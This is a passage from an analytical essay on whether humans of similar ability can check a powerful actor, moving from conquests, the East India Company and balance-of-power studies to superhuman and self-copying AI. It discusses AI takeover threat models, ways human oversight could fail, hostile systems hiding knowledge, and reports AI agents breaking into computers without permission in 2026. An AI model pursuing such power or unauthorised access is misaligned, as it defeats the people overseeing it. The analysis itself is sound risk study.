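The cases also include only winners. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that failed to arrest Cortés, later marched about 300 men into Florida, and four of them survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, the port that guards the Red Sea, in 1513, so the old trade route to Europe stayed open. When the Portuguese tried to force their way into trade with China, Ming fleets beat them in 1521 and 1522. Chinese officials then had workshops copy the Portuguese guns.

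Everyone in these stories had the same kind of brain, but similar minds did not produce parity, because the conquerors were ahead in knowledge, equipment and immunity to disease. The argument needs knowledge to spread from one group to the others to get from premise 2 to premise 3, and an ocean had prevented that.

### A company that ruled a subcontinent

Grace's corporation objection assumes that companies have been contained, and the English East India Company comes closest to being a counterexample. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade with Asia. According to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019), its head office had only 35 permanent employees a century later.

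In 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, led about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was perhaps fifteen times as large. Clive won at Plassey largely because one of the opposing generals, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed with him to hold back his troops. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers. By 1803 the company had about 200,000, twice as many as the British army.

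The company didn't outthink its Indian rivals, who soon learned to drill and arm their infantry in the European way. Mysore destroyed one of the company's forces in 1780. Dalrymple stresses that the company, backed by Bengal's revenue, could borrow more than its rivals, partly from Indian bankers who trusted it to repay. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to superintelligence, treats the company as a template for AI systems that people bring in to manage trade or finance and that end up controlling what a society depends on.

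The British state eventually stopped the company from becoming a power in its own right. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to regulate how the company governed. In 1784 the government set up a board to supervise its political decisions, in 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to competitors, and in 1833 it ended the company's trading altogether. In 1857 most of the company's Bengal army rebelled, and the next year the Crown took over its territory.

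For much of that time the company had more soldiers than the state that was taking its powers away. But the soldiers were in India, while the directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where the courts could reach them. The officers were British subjects, and the company needed Parliament to renew its charter about every twenty years. Ministers could use these advantages without being cleverer than the directors. The company's Indian subjects, however, gained little from this. A famine in 1769–70 may have killed millions of them while the company kept collecting taxes, and Britain went on ruling the subcontinent after it removed the company.

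### When the balance of power fails

Scholars of international relations have their own version of premise 4. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential, argued that no state can dominate the rest for long, because when one grows too strong, the others copy its methods and build up their own forces, or join together against it. He based this on European history but thought it had held "through all of the centuries we can contemplate."

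Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, tested the theory against eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome and the wars that united China. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth wrote in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony", meaning that one state controls the foreign policy of others. They counted a system of states as dominated if a single state had political and military control over most of it.

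A larger set of cases gives a less one-sided result. *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (Oxford University Press, 2019) reports a survey of more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, which found balanced and unbalanced systems about equally common. Europe, where the theory originated, was the exception because no state had dominated it. The article's main example of lasting dominance is China, but its claim that China never relapsed into rival states after Qin united it in 221 BC is too strong. China split several times, including into north and south from 317 to 589.

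Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons why the two remedies, copying and coalitions, can fail. Copying a successful rival often requires reforms that hurt powerful people at home, who then block them. In Chu, another of the states that fought for control of ancient China, a minister named Wu Qi cut the privileges of the nobles. They murdered him in 381 BC, as soon as the king who had protected him died, and most of his reforms were abandoned. Clever people in Chu had seen what was needed but lacked the power to make it last. Qin killed its own reformer, Shang Yang, a few decades later but kept his reforms, and it eventually conquered Chu.

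Coalitions fail even when their members reason well, because each would rather let the others fight. Suppose a rising power has five neighbours, and any three of them could stop it by joining forces. Each would gain more from stopping it than it would lose by joining. If all five join, any one of them can leave without changing the result, so each is tempted to. If none has joined, a single volunteer would suffer losses and achieve nothing. The only stable outcomes are that exactly three join or that none do. If three do join, the rising power can break the coalition by bribing or frightening just one of them.

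Neighbours may also misjudge which state to fear. In about 201 BC, several Greek states worried about the kings of Macedon and Syria asked Rome for help. Rome defeated both kings, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece.

Whether other states combine against a leader also depends on its aims. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that coalitions against a dominant state were frequent in Europe over the last five centuries but much rarer against the leading sea power. When power at sea became more concentrated, states formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leader, and allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers mainly want access to markets, whereas land powers threaten to take territory. A leader that offers trade can therefore get very far ahead without other states combining against it.

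A weaker version of the theory may survive. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a 2009 post about a review of four books, rejects the strong versions but suggests that states might still feel pressure to resist the most powerful one, even if the system doesn't end up balanced. About the most we can claim for premise 4 is that organisations with similar minds may be able to check one another, but often don't.

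None of these dominant states ruled the world, however. Rome never conquered Parthia, and neither could have reached Mexico. Dominance over a region also falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States shows. Around 2011, Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* described an American military ten times as powerful as any other, with close to half the world's defence spending and a navy stronger than all the others combined. Yet the United States fought the Taliban for twenty years and then left Afghanistan to them. By 2024 its share of world military spending had fallen to about 37%, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2023 the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth still thought the United States was safely ahead of China, while a reply published by the Cato Institute called a world with one dominant power "an artifact of the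 past".

### What else restrains the powerful

Similar minds can't be the whole explanation, then, and there are several other candidates. They work in different ways, and each has failed somewhere.

Law restrains a firm because a state can seize its property, cancel its charter or jail its managers, and the firm can't threaten anything comparable in return. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split Standard Oil, which refined most of the country's oil, into 34 companies. But the strongest states can refuse to obey a court. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States ignored the judgment.

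Trading partners can withhold something the stronger side needs. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. When it restricted exports during the tariff dispute of 2025, some American and European car plants stopped work, and the United States lifted some of its own export restrictions to get supplies moving again. How well this works depends on how long each side can hold out and how quickly it can find another supplier. Using the threat once gives the other side a reason to build its own refineries, so the threat weakens over time.

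Personal liability works because a firm's managers bear risks that the firm doesn't. A 10% chance of a fine may not deter a company from an illegal scheme, but a 10% chance of prison may deter the person who has to sign it. In 2006 a judge sentenced Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of the energy company Enron, to 24 years for fraud, although he later won a shorter sentence. Personal liability has a much weaker record against conquest. Parliament investigated the fortune Clive had made in Bengal and let him keep it. It also impeached Warren Hastings, who had governed the East India Company's Indian territory, and acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial.

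Staff can refuse orders or leave, and this check can bring down a government. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. The 1857 rebellion, which began among the East India Company's own soldiers, led to the end of the Company's rule in India. But staff can also use this power to protect their leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and he was back within five days. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* counts this as a case in which a formal check, here the board's power to dismiss him, existed but didn't work.

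Departing staff also take knowledge with them, which makes it hard to keep a lead built on what employees know. In 1957 eight engineers and scientists left William Shockley's semiconductor company to found a competitor, Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. States keep knowledge to themselves for longer, but not forever. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested one in August 1949.

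Distance protected most people for most of history, because armies weaken as they travel. Kaufman and colleagues borrow a term for this, the "loss-of-strength gradient". If a state's strength halves every 2,000 kilometres, a state five times as strong as its rival loses its whole advantage after about 4,600 kilometres (2,000 × log₂5). If better transport means that strength halves only every 8,000 kilometres, that distance grows to about 18,600 kilometres, and almost nowhere on Earth is further away.

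Distance also limits how much a ruler can govern after winning. One reader, discussing Kokotajlo's talk, suggested that large premodern empires reached a limit of about 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. But the Qing dynasty, founded by Manchu invaders, ruled far more people and lasted more than 250 years, so the limit isn't fixed, and rulers can raise it with better officials, roads and records.

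### What a lead looks like among firms

Companies provide much more data than empires, and the data show what happens to leads when most of these checks apply at once. Robert Axtell (2001), in *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes*, examined American census figures covering about 5.5 million firms in 1997. The average firm had 19 employees. The share of firms with at least s employees was roughly proportional to

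s^(−1.06)

so firms with at least ten times as many employees were about 11 times as rare. This held from the smallest firms up to the very largest.

The curve doesn't bend downwards at large sizes, as it should if diminishing returns stopped firms from growing beyond a certain point and made larger ones much rarer. The data therefore fit badly with the idea that bureaucracy limits how big companies can get, though the costs of size could still slow them all down by a similar amount.

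The curve also doesn't imply that the largest firms are the cleverest. Economists can produce a similar curve by assuming that every firm's size changes by a random percentage each year, whatever its size, and that firms cannot shrink below a minimum. If firms have an even chance each year of growing or shrinking by a factor of 1.2, then after 25 years about one in five will be roughly 2.5 times its original size or larger, and just as many will have shrunk by that factor or more. Some firms become giants through a run of good years, and a run of bad years can shrink them again.

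Leading firms do lose their position. Of the 500 companies on *Fortune* magazine's 1955 list of the largest American firms, 52 were still on the list in 2019, according to a count by Mark Perry, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute. If firms dropped out at a steady rate, about half of those remaining would have left every 20 years. That figure exaggerates the decline, because many firms left through mergers and the early lists covered only industrial companies. Ordinary firms disappear faster. Daepp, Hamilton, West and Bettencourt (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms and found that about half were gone within roughly a decade, mostly through mergers and regardless of their age.

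So large companies keep their lead for longer than most companies survive, but rarely for more than a few decades. Walmart, the largest private employer in the United States, employs only about 1% of the country's workers. The share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations has risen for a century, as Kwon and colleagues found, but different companies have held the top places over that time. Large firms have grown relative to small ones as a group, but no single firm has pulled ahead of all the others.

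States keep their leads much longer than firms do. The United States has had the world's largest economy by most measures since the late nineteenth century, and imperial China was the leading power in East Asia for most of the period from 1300 to 1900. One likely reason is that a rival firm can hire the leader's best people and borrow money to build the same factory, but a rival state can't get the leader's farmland, rivers and population that way.

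### A cause or a condition?

People in Assyria, Europe, Mexico and Silicon Valley have had much the same range of minds, yet parity held in some of these places and failed in others. Because the similarity of minds was constant, it can't explain why the results differed. Distance, law, money, disease and the state of alliances did vary, so they can explain it.

Similarity might still be necessary, just as a fire needs oxygen even though oxygen doesn't explain why one house burns down and the next doesn't. We can tell by asking what each check requires of the people who apply it. The table gives a judgement for each check, based on the cases above rather than on measurement.

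| Check | Against large firms | Against the strongest states | What it requires of the people applying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law backed by a state | Strong | Weak | Detecting and proving what happened |
| Trading partners | Moderate | Moderate | Knowing what the other side can't replace |
| Managers' liability | Moderate | Weak | Tracing a decision to a person |
| Staff refusing or leaving | Moderate | Moderate | Seeing what an order is for |
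| Distance | Weak | Strong once, much weaker now | Nothing |
| Diffusion | Strong | Strong but slow | Understanding and reproducing what the leader did |
| Coalitions | Occasional | Mixed | Spotting the threat early and trusting one another |

Law is probably the main reason for parity between firms, with diffusion a close second. The East India Company is the best evidence, since it came closest to becoming a state in places British law could hardly reach, and gave way where the law could reach it. Distance did much to keep the strongest states in check until ships and railways improved. In Europe, coalitions and copying kept them in check, and since 1945 nuclear weapons have probably mattered more than either. Even nuclear weapons may not be a complete safeguard, since Monteiro mentions the possibility that the United States could have destroyed Russia's arsenal before Russia used it.

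Every check in the table except distance requires somebody to understand something, but not a great deal. Followers need only recognise that the leader's invention works and make their own, which takes less ability than inventing it. Ming officials copied Portuguese guns, and within about four years of Atahualpa's capture, Manco Inca was riding a captured horse into battle. This requirement is much weaker than premise 1's narrow band. It also fits the evidence that people differ a good deal in ability, because someone of average ability can use, and often repair, a machine that only a few people could have designed.

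Similarity therefore looks more like a condition for the other checks than a separate cause, and it may be better described as a threshold than as equality. Above the threshold, parity depends on whether rivals can copy an advantage before its owner uses it to conquer them. Cortés brought down the Aztecs in a little over two years, less time than the Incas later took to start using horses. The Soviet Union took four years to copy the bomb, and the United States, which had only a small stock of bombs for most of that time, didn't try to use its monopoly to dominate the world. Being able to understand an advantage eventually doesn't help rivals if its owner can make it permanent first.

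Understanding a threat isn't enough to stop it either. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, an essay its author drafted with an AI model, imagines a society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy, that share a limited supply of computing power. One gets slightly ahead and uses its lead to acquire more computing power. It can foresee that this will eventually ruin the society, but it carries on because the others will suffer first. The essay argues that only a rule imposed by the rest can stop the leader, and that the leader will try to shape their beliefs so that they don't want one. In the story, a small lead always grows, which the figures on firms contradict. But it makes the same point as Chu and the five neighbours, that equally clever rivals can see a danger coming and still fail to act together.

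## What changes if a system thinks far above the human level?

Rivals sometimes fail to stop a powerful organisation even when they can see what it is doing. They would do worse if they couldn't see it, which is the worry behind premise 5, that an advanced AI could think far better or faster than people do. The model in which a group keeps the best of its members' ideas gives a rough idea of how large a gap in the quality of thinking humans could make up for by having more people.

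### How many people would match one better mind?

Suppose a machine's ordinary idea is k standard deviations better than the average human idea. How many people would each have to offer an idea before one of those ideas matched the machine's?

If human ideas follow a normal curve, a share Φ(k) of them fall below that level and 1 − Φ(k) reach it. So n people produce n(1 − Φ(k)) ideas that good on average, and this number reaches one when

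n = 1 / (1 − Φ(k))

| Standard deviations above the human average (k) | Score, if the average is 100 and the standard deviation 20 | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 740 |
| 4 | 180 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 220 | 1 billion |
| 7 | 240 | 780 billion |

A medium-sized company could match a mind three standard deviations above average. Matching one at seven would take almost a hundred times as many people as are alive. These groups have about a 63% chance of producing at least one idea good enough. (The best of two million ideas already scores 200 on average, but only because a few spectacular ideas pull the average up. A group of that size would fall short more often than not.)

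The figures depend heavily on how the quality of ideas is distributed. On a normal curve, the whole human race could not match a machine whose ideas are seven standard deviations above average. But on a Pareto curve where ideas twice as good are eight times as rare, it takes only about 430 people to produce an idea that good, so a single company could keep up. O'Boyle and Aguinis's data on output make such a curve a serious possibility. There could also be a limit to how good human ideas can get, in which case no number of people could match a machine that exceeds it.

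The formula also assumes that people's ideas are independent. If half the variation in quality is common to everyone, and that half is only average, matching a mind at three standard deviations takes about 90,000 people instead of 740, and matching one at five takes 1.3 trillion. The group must also recognise its best idea. If its ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, an idea rated six standard deviations above average is actually about three above, so matching a mind at three takes a billion people instead of 740.

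Finally, the formula puts all ideas on one scale, but a machine might be brilliant at designing a financial fraud and poor at guessing how a suspicious clerk will react to it. It would then have a different k for each part of the plan, and the plan could fail at its weakest part.

### Thinking faster

A fast mind gets more done in a given time and also gives each response sooner. An organisation can get the first benefit by hiring, but it mostly can't get the second.

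If a 100-day job includes ten days of steps that must be done one after another, it takes at least ten days, however many people share it. A mind of ordinary ability that thought 100 times as fast would finish it alone in one day. In a contest this difference accumulates, because a machine that needs an hour for each decision makes 168 decisions in the time a board that meets once a week makes one.

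A fast mind can also use its extra time to have more ideas and keep the best, but this is an inefficient way to get better ones. A mind of average quality would have to think 740 times as fast as a person to match one that was three standard deviations better, and 3.5 million times as fast to match one that was five better. It would have to be faster still if its later ideas resembled its earlier ones.

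Chess programs make it hard to separate speed from quality, because they find better moves largely by examining far more positions than a person can. But fast search doesn't fully explain their strength. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a survey of recent chess research, describes a neural network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions an engine had already evaluated. The network played at grandmaster level without any explicit search.

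### What rivals would lose

A rival can often work out what a company might do next by asking what it would do in the company's place. Arbital says companies are therefore not "cognitively uncontainable", its term for a mind whose options others can't list in advance. This method breaks down against a much better mind. If a state set a million people to anticipate a mind five standard deviations above average, the normal curve implies about a one in four chance that any of them would think of something as good as its ordinary idea. At six standard deviations, the chance would be one in a thousand. Even someone who had an equally good idea might not have guessed the one the mind would choose.

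People could still foresee the result, even if they couldn't predict the system's individual actions. A spectator who has no idea what a chess engine will play next can safely bet that it will beat a club player. Foreseeing the result would give people good reason to worry, but they still wouldn't know which actions to guard against.

Rivals might also see a move and misjudge it, as the commentator did with AlphaGo's move 37. Courts, and employees who might refuse an order, also depend on being able to recognise what they see.

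Imitation might survive better, and chess offers some evidence. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that when chess computers first spread, players who trained with them improved, although they got no practice in exploiting typically human mistakes. Ciancarini and Pareschi report an experiment by Schut and colleagues with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers extracted concepts from the program that did not appear in human games and showed examples to four elite grandmasters, who then played better in the test positions.

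Weaker minds can therefore learn from a stronger one, but AlphaZero was unusually easy to learn from. Researchers could look inside it and make it play as often as they liked, while a hostile system would have strong reasons to hide what it knew. The grandmasters also picked up only part of what AlphaZero had learned, and no human plays nearly as well as the best engines.

### What can one mind do without a society?

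Grace, who compared the Stone Age genius with the average modern American, thinks this picture gives too much credit to individual minds. She argues that someone twice as clever as everyone else earns a larger share of the same technology everybody else can buy, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

The objection is strongest for work in which people's outputs add together. Hunter and colleagues put the standard deviation of output in complex jobs at 48% of the average. If that scale continued linearly, a worker seven standard deviations above average would do the work of about 4.4 average workers. When only the best idea counts, the same worker would match about 780 billion people, because a normal curve puts only one person in 780 billion that far above average. The strength of the objection therefore depends mostly on which kind of work leads to power, and Grace's own example,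 the Manhattan Project, needed both kinds.

Grace allows in a footnote for tasks where adding more people doesn't help. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine, but nobody can solve one of difficulty ten. Then humanity can't solve a problem of difficulty ten, however many people try. The first machine that can is only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it is better at that task than all of humanity.

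She also accepts that machines would probably draw on shared knowledge better than people do, but it is unclear whether people would give them the jobs and rights they need to use it. Some knowledge has also never been written down. A factory owner benefits from what the builders knew without knowing it personally, and a machine that has read the whole internet might lack that knowledge too.

Grace expects that if people employ a machine, the results of its thinking will go to customers and the money to its owners. The machine would then add to everyone's knowledge without building up a private store of it. That seems a good description of a machine somewhat above the human level, but it depends on the machine having no better option than selling its work.

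### People with engines

Grace also objects to comparing machines with unaided people. An AI that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. She concedes that a machine doing the whole job has some advantages, since it can fit every step to the final goal and doesn't have to stop to pick up a tool. She expects this to matter in fast exchanges and much less in big single decisions, where the few seconds it takes to find a calculator make little difference.

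Chess players have been teaming up with engines since 1998, when Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which players could consult one. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that between 2005 and 2008, teams of people and engines, known as centaurs, did better in "freestyle" tournaments than the best humans or the best machines alone. Kasparov, quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024), concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat either a strong computer or a strong player who worked badly with a machine.

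*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same 112 chess players did with and without engines between 2000 and 2017. In ordinary games, a rating one standard deviation (183 points) higher raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. This advantage almost disappeared when players could consult engines. It also disappeared in tournaments where the engines played by themselves and people only chose and tuned them, though that result rests on just 122 games. People's results still differed, but they depended on skill at working with engines, which was unrelated or negatively related to skill at chess.

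The players' average rating was a little over 1,800, and the engines' was 3,155. Ratings for people and engines are only roughly comparable, but the gap is more than seven times the players' standard deviation. The case in the bottom row of the table exists, at least in chess.

People's contribution has since shrunk. In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) describes winning games by looking further ahead than the engines of the time. In one game, the engines gave a high score to a line that kept an extra pawn but led to a dead draw. Edwards had prepared a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for them to find. He thinks newer engines, which use neural networks, have closed most of these gaps. Hans Berliner won the fifth correspondence world championship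 with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws in 136 games. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) attributes all ten wins to the death of a former champion during the event. Ten players shared the title. Some correspondence players insist that drawing at this level still takes enormous human effort. The results can't show whether they are right, because every player was a person using an engine and no engine played alone.

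Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish between a machine helping a person and the two having synergy. Let P be performance, H the human and A the machine. The machine helps the person if P(H + A) is greater than P(H). The pair has synergy only if P(H + A) is also greater than P(A). If a person scores 60, a machine 90 and the two together 85, the machine has raised the person's score by 25 points, but the pair scores five points less than the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which, on average, machines helped people but the pairs did no better than the better partner alone. When the machine is far ahead, a person has more chances to worsen its choices than to improve them.

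That is an average, and some pairs do better. Shoresh simulated teams made up of a strong engine and a network that imitated human players, and found large potential gains if the right partner chose each move. A chess expert could identify only a small part of these opportunities, and a second network, trained without chess expertise, identified more. So the machine was also better at picking out when to trust the human-like player, a job that people might hope to keep.

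Grace's objection therefore partly holds. People with good enough tools can keep up with a powerful machine, but increasingly by doing what the tools recommend. They would need tools that they could trust and that were about as good as the system they faced. Grace thinks distrust also works in people's favour, because employers may prefer a slightly worse worker or tool to a machine whose motives they can't check.

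### How much room is there above people?

The drawn games also show that some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and Grace guesses that forks are already 95% as good as they can be. Other tasks are so hard that even a far better mind would gain little. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A forecaster whose starting measurements were a thousand times as accurate could then predict the weather only about 20 days further ahead. If errors in predicting wars and elections grow in the same way, unexpected events would soon upset even a superhuman planner's long-term plans.

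*How Smart Are Humans?* argues more generally that extracting knowledge from data takes a certain minimum of computation, and that the human brain might already be fairly close to the best possible method. If so, machines would get ahead mainly by using more computing power, which people could control. One reader replied that human researchers are obviously far from the best possible, and gave the example of a simple component for neural networks. A paper showed its advantages in 2000, but the field ignored it for about a decade before almost everyone adopted it. The author answered that any mind with limited time has to skip most of what it could read, and will miss things that look obvious afterwards. Neither of them could say how much better than a human mind another mind could be.

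Grace guesses that there is a lot of room to do better than humans, especially where people use clumsy methods. Before calculators, for example, one might have predicted that machines would far outdo people at arithmetic, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

The best reply to the objection is that parity depends on contests, where a slight advantage over the opponent can be enough. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points, however far both are from perfect play. A machine could therefore beat people at a task without creating much more value than they do.

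But the correspondence games also show that extra strength stops winning once both sides avoid serious mistakes, because they then draw. A weaker side may therefore be able to hold out by defending well enough, without matching the stronger one. Nuclear deterrence may work in a similar way. Unaided people are far from defending that well in chess, though, and no one knows whether such a level of defence exists in business, politics or computer security.

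### Can experts out-argue a machine?

Persuasion is a better test than chess, because powerful people depend on others' co-operation and persuasion was one of the advantages on Arbital's list.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A comparison group talked with an AI about a non-political topic.

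The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also held a tournament to find the most persuasive members of the public, and hired professional canvassers at £140 an hour.

| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
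| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching directly tested whether people could match the AI by imitating it. The 43 debaters who came back practised against the AI that had beaten them, read the instructions it had worked from, and looked at what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made about 50% more claims than before. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

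The AI's lead came from speed and volume. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. The study found no sign that the AI used arguments people couldn't have thought of. Because the researchers shortened and delayed the replies at the same time, the study can't separate the effect of writing more from the effect of replying sooner.

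More speed probably wouldn't help much within one conversation, because the system already writes faster than people can read. People need over a minute to read 294 words.

The study also shows that a large k can give only a small advantage. Persuaders in the same group differed very little. Hackenburg and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.7 points for the debaters, which puts the AI more than eight standard deviations above their average. Recruiting more debaters would have almost no chance of finding one who could match it. Yet the AI's lead was only about six points out of 100, and most of it didn't last. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4.

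In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

It is also hard to get people to have a 14-minute conversation in ordinary life, when nobody is paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is, and that friends or doctors may have an influence that strangers lack. For the near future, they worry most about who gains from these AI systems. Rich campaigns could buy the best ones, and even if everyone could buy them, the companies that build them could still decide which positions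 they argue for.

### Waiting for experiments

A mind also needs information and materials to work with. Amdahl's formula applies here, with experiments as the part that doesn't get faster. If developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight of laboratory work and trials, infinitely fast thinking would cut the total from ten years to eight, making the project only 1.25 times as fast. Grace expects AI to speed up science most in fields where thinking is the main bottleneck, and she doesn't count medicine among them.

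The best reply is that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments, because a scientist with good judgement skips the ones that won't work. If a machine needed only a quarter of the laboratory work and trials, the eight years would become two. It is unclear how far this could go, since a two-year trial can't show whether patients will survive for five years.

One of Arbital's examples has since partly come true. In it, a machine cracks protein folding, uses the knowledge to develop its own organisms, and gains such a strong position that it can ignore everyone else's bargaining power. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold solved a large part of the problem by predicting the shapes of proteins very accurately. It saved biologists a great deal of work, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but it gave nobody anything close to world domination. Predicting a protein's shape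 is only one step towards designing an organism, and the other steps need laboratories, living cells and people willing to do the work. AlphaFold was also not built to carry out those steps, so its history is evidence about how far one breakthrough goes, but not about what a determined superintelligence would do with it.

### Superhuman skill and power

Mathematics now comes closest to Grace's problem of difficulty ten. By autumn 2026, AI systems had gone from solving school competition problems to proving results that specialists had not managed to prove. Mathematicians couldn't have foreseen many of these proofs, but they can often recognise a correct one, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. Some proofs are written in a form that a computer can check line by line. Errors in the others may go unnoticed for a while.

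Computer security is less reassuring, because a defender may not learn that an attack is possible until it succeeds. The strongest AI systems can now find and exploit weaknesses in software with little help. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into organisations' computers without permission. People detected the intrusions only afterwards. Investigators then worked out what the agents had done, and developers paused some of their work and restricted access to the most capable tools.

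None of this has given an AI system lasting power of its own. Chess engines have been better than every human for about twenty years and control nothing. The money and influence have gone to the people and companies that own the systems. This fits Grace's view that power depends on the positions society grants, but chess engines don't seek power, so their failure to get it is weak evidence about a system that did. The break-ins are more informative, because the agents used skill alone to gain access that nobody had agreed to give them. They kept that access only until people noticed, and a more capable system would presumably be harder to detect.

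## What changes if a system can copy itself?

A machine could also upset parity without thinking any better than people do, if a company could run enough copies of it. Under Premise 5, an AI might add thinking power without the usual losses, since a company that owns an AI system can start another copy instead of hiring another person. Some losses in human organisations arise because the staff are separate people with their own lives, and copying might remove those losses. Others would affect any large group whose members have to work together, including a group of copies.

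### What copying removes

Copying makes the biggest difference to recruitment and training. An engineer spends nearly twenty years in education and then has to learn how the company works. A developer pays only once to train a model. Each copy starts with everything the model learned in training and costs only the computing power needed to run it. A company can start a thousand copies in the morning and stop them in the evening.

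A company that grows by copying also doesn't have to settle for less able staff. By Hunter and colleagues' figures, a worker two standard deviations above average in a complex job produces almost twice as much as an average one. Only about one person in 44 is that good, so a company that wants 10,000 of them has to outbid other employers. If it had a machine that good, it could run 10,000 copies instead.

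The system couldn't resign and found a competitor, as eight of William Shockley's staff did in 1957, so one route by which knowledge reaches rivals would close. But a thief who copied the model's files would get the whole workforce. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Rodriguez that security experts at the leading AI companies assume China has probably got into their systems already. His account is second-hand, but it suggests that knowledge might keep reaching rivals.

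Brooks's law still applies to copies, but more weakly. A new copy knows what the model learned in training, but not what the other copies have found out since the project began. The company can start the new copy from a running one, with its whole record of the work so far. But the two then learn different things, and today's systems have no good way to merge what they have learned, so the copies have to write to each other, as people do.

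The same distinction applies to orders. In Williamson's account, firms lose part of a superior's intention at every level. Some is lost because subordinates want something else or read their instructions differently, and that part should shrink if the manager and the subordinate are copies. If each handover lost 1% of the intention instead of 10%, five handovers would keep 95% of it instead of 59%. The rest is lost because managers can't pass on everything they know. Copies have this problem too, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study of AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act over many steps). A single agent can refer back to everything it has done, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages. They call this a "coordination tax".

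Copying also does not change the number of pairs in a group. Machines read and write much faster than people, but this makes larger teams more productive only if talking speeds up more than work does. In the example where every pair of colleagues talks for half an hour in a 40-hour week, the most productive team has 40 members. If work and talk both become 100 times as fast, the most productive team still has 40 members but finishes sooner. If only talk becomes 100 times as fast, the most productive size rises to about 4,000.

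### How many copies could a company run?

The number of copies, N, is the computing power available, C, divided by the computing power that one copy needs, c:

N = C / c

The best-known early estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky assumed that developers would build the first system with human-level skills in about 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky argued that so many systems with ordinary human abilities could defeat humanity if they worked together, because they could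 earn money, rent more computers and grow in number.

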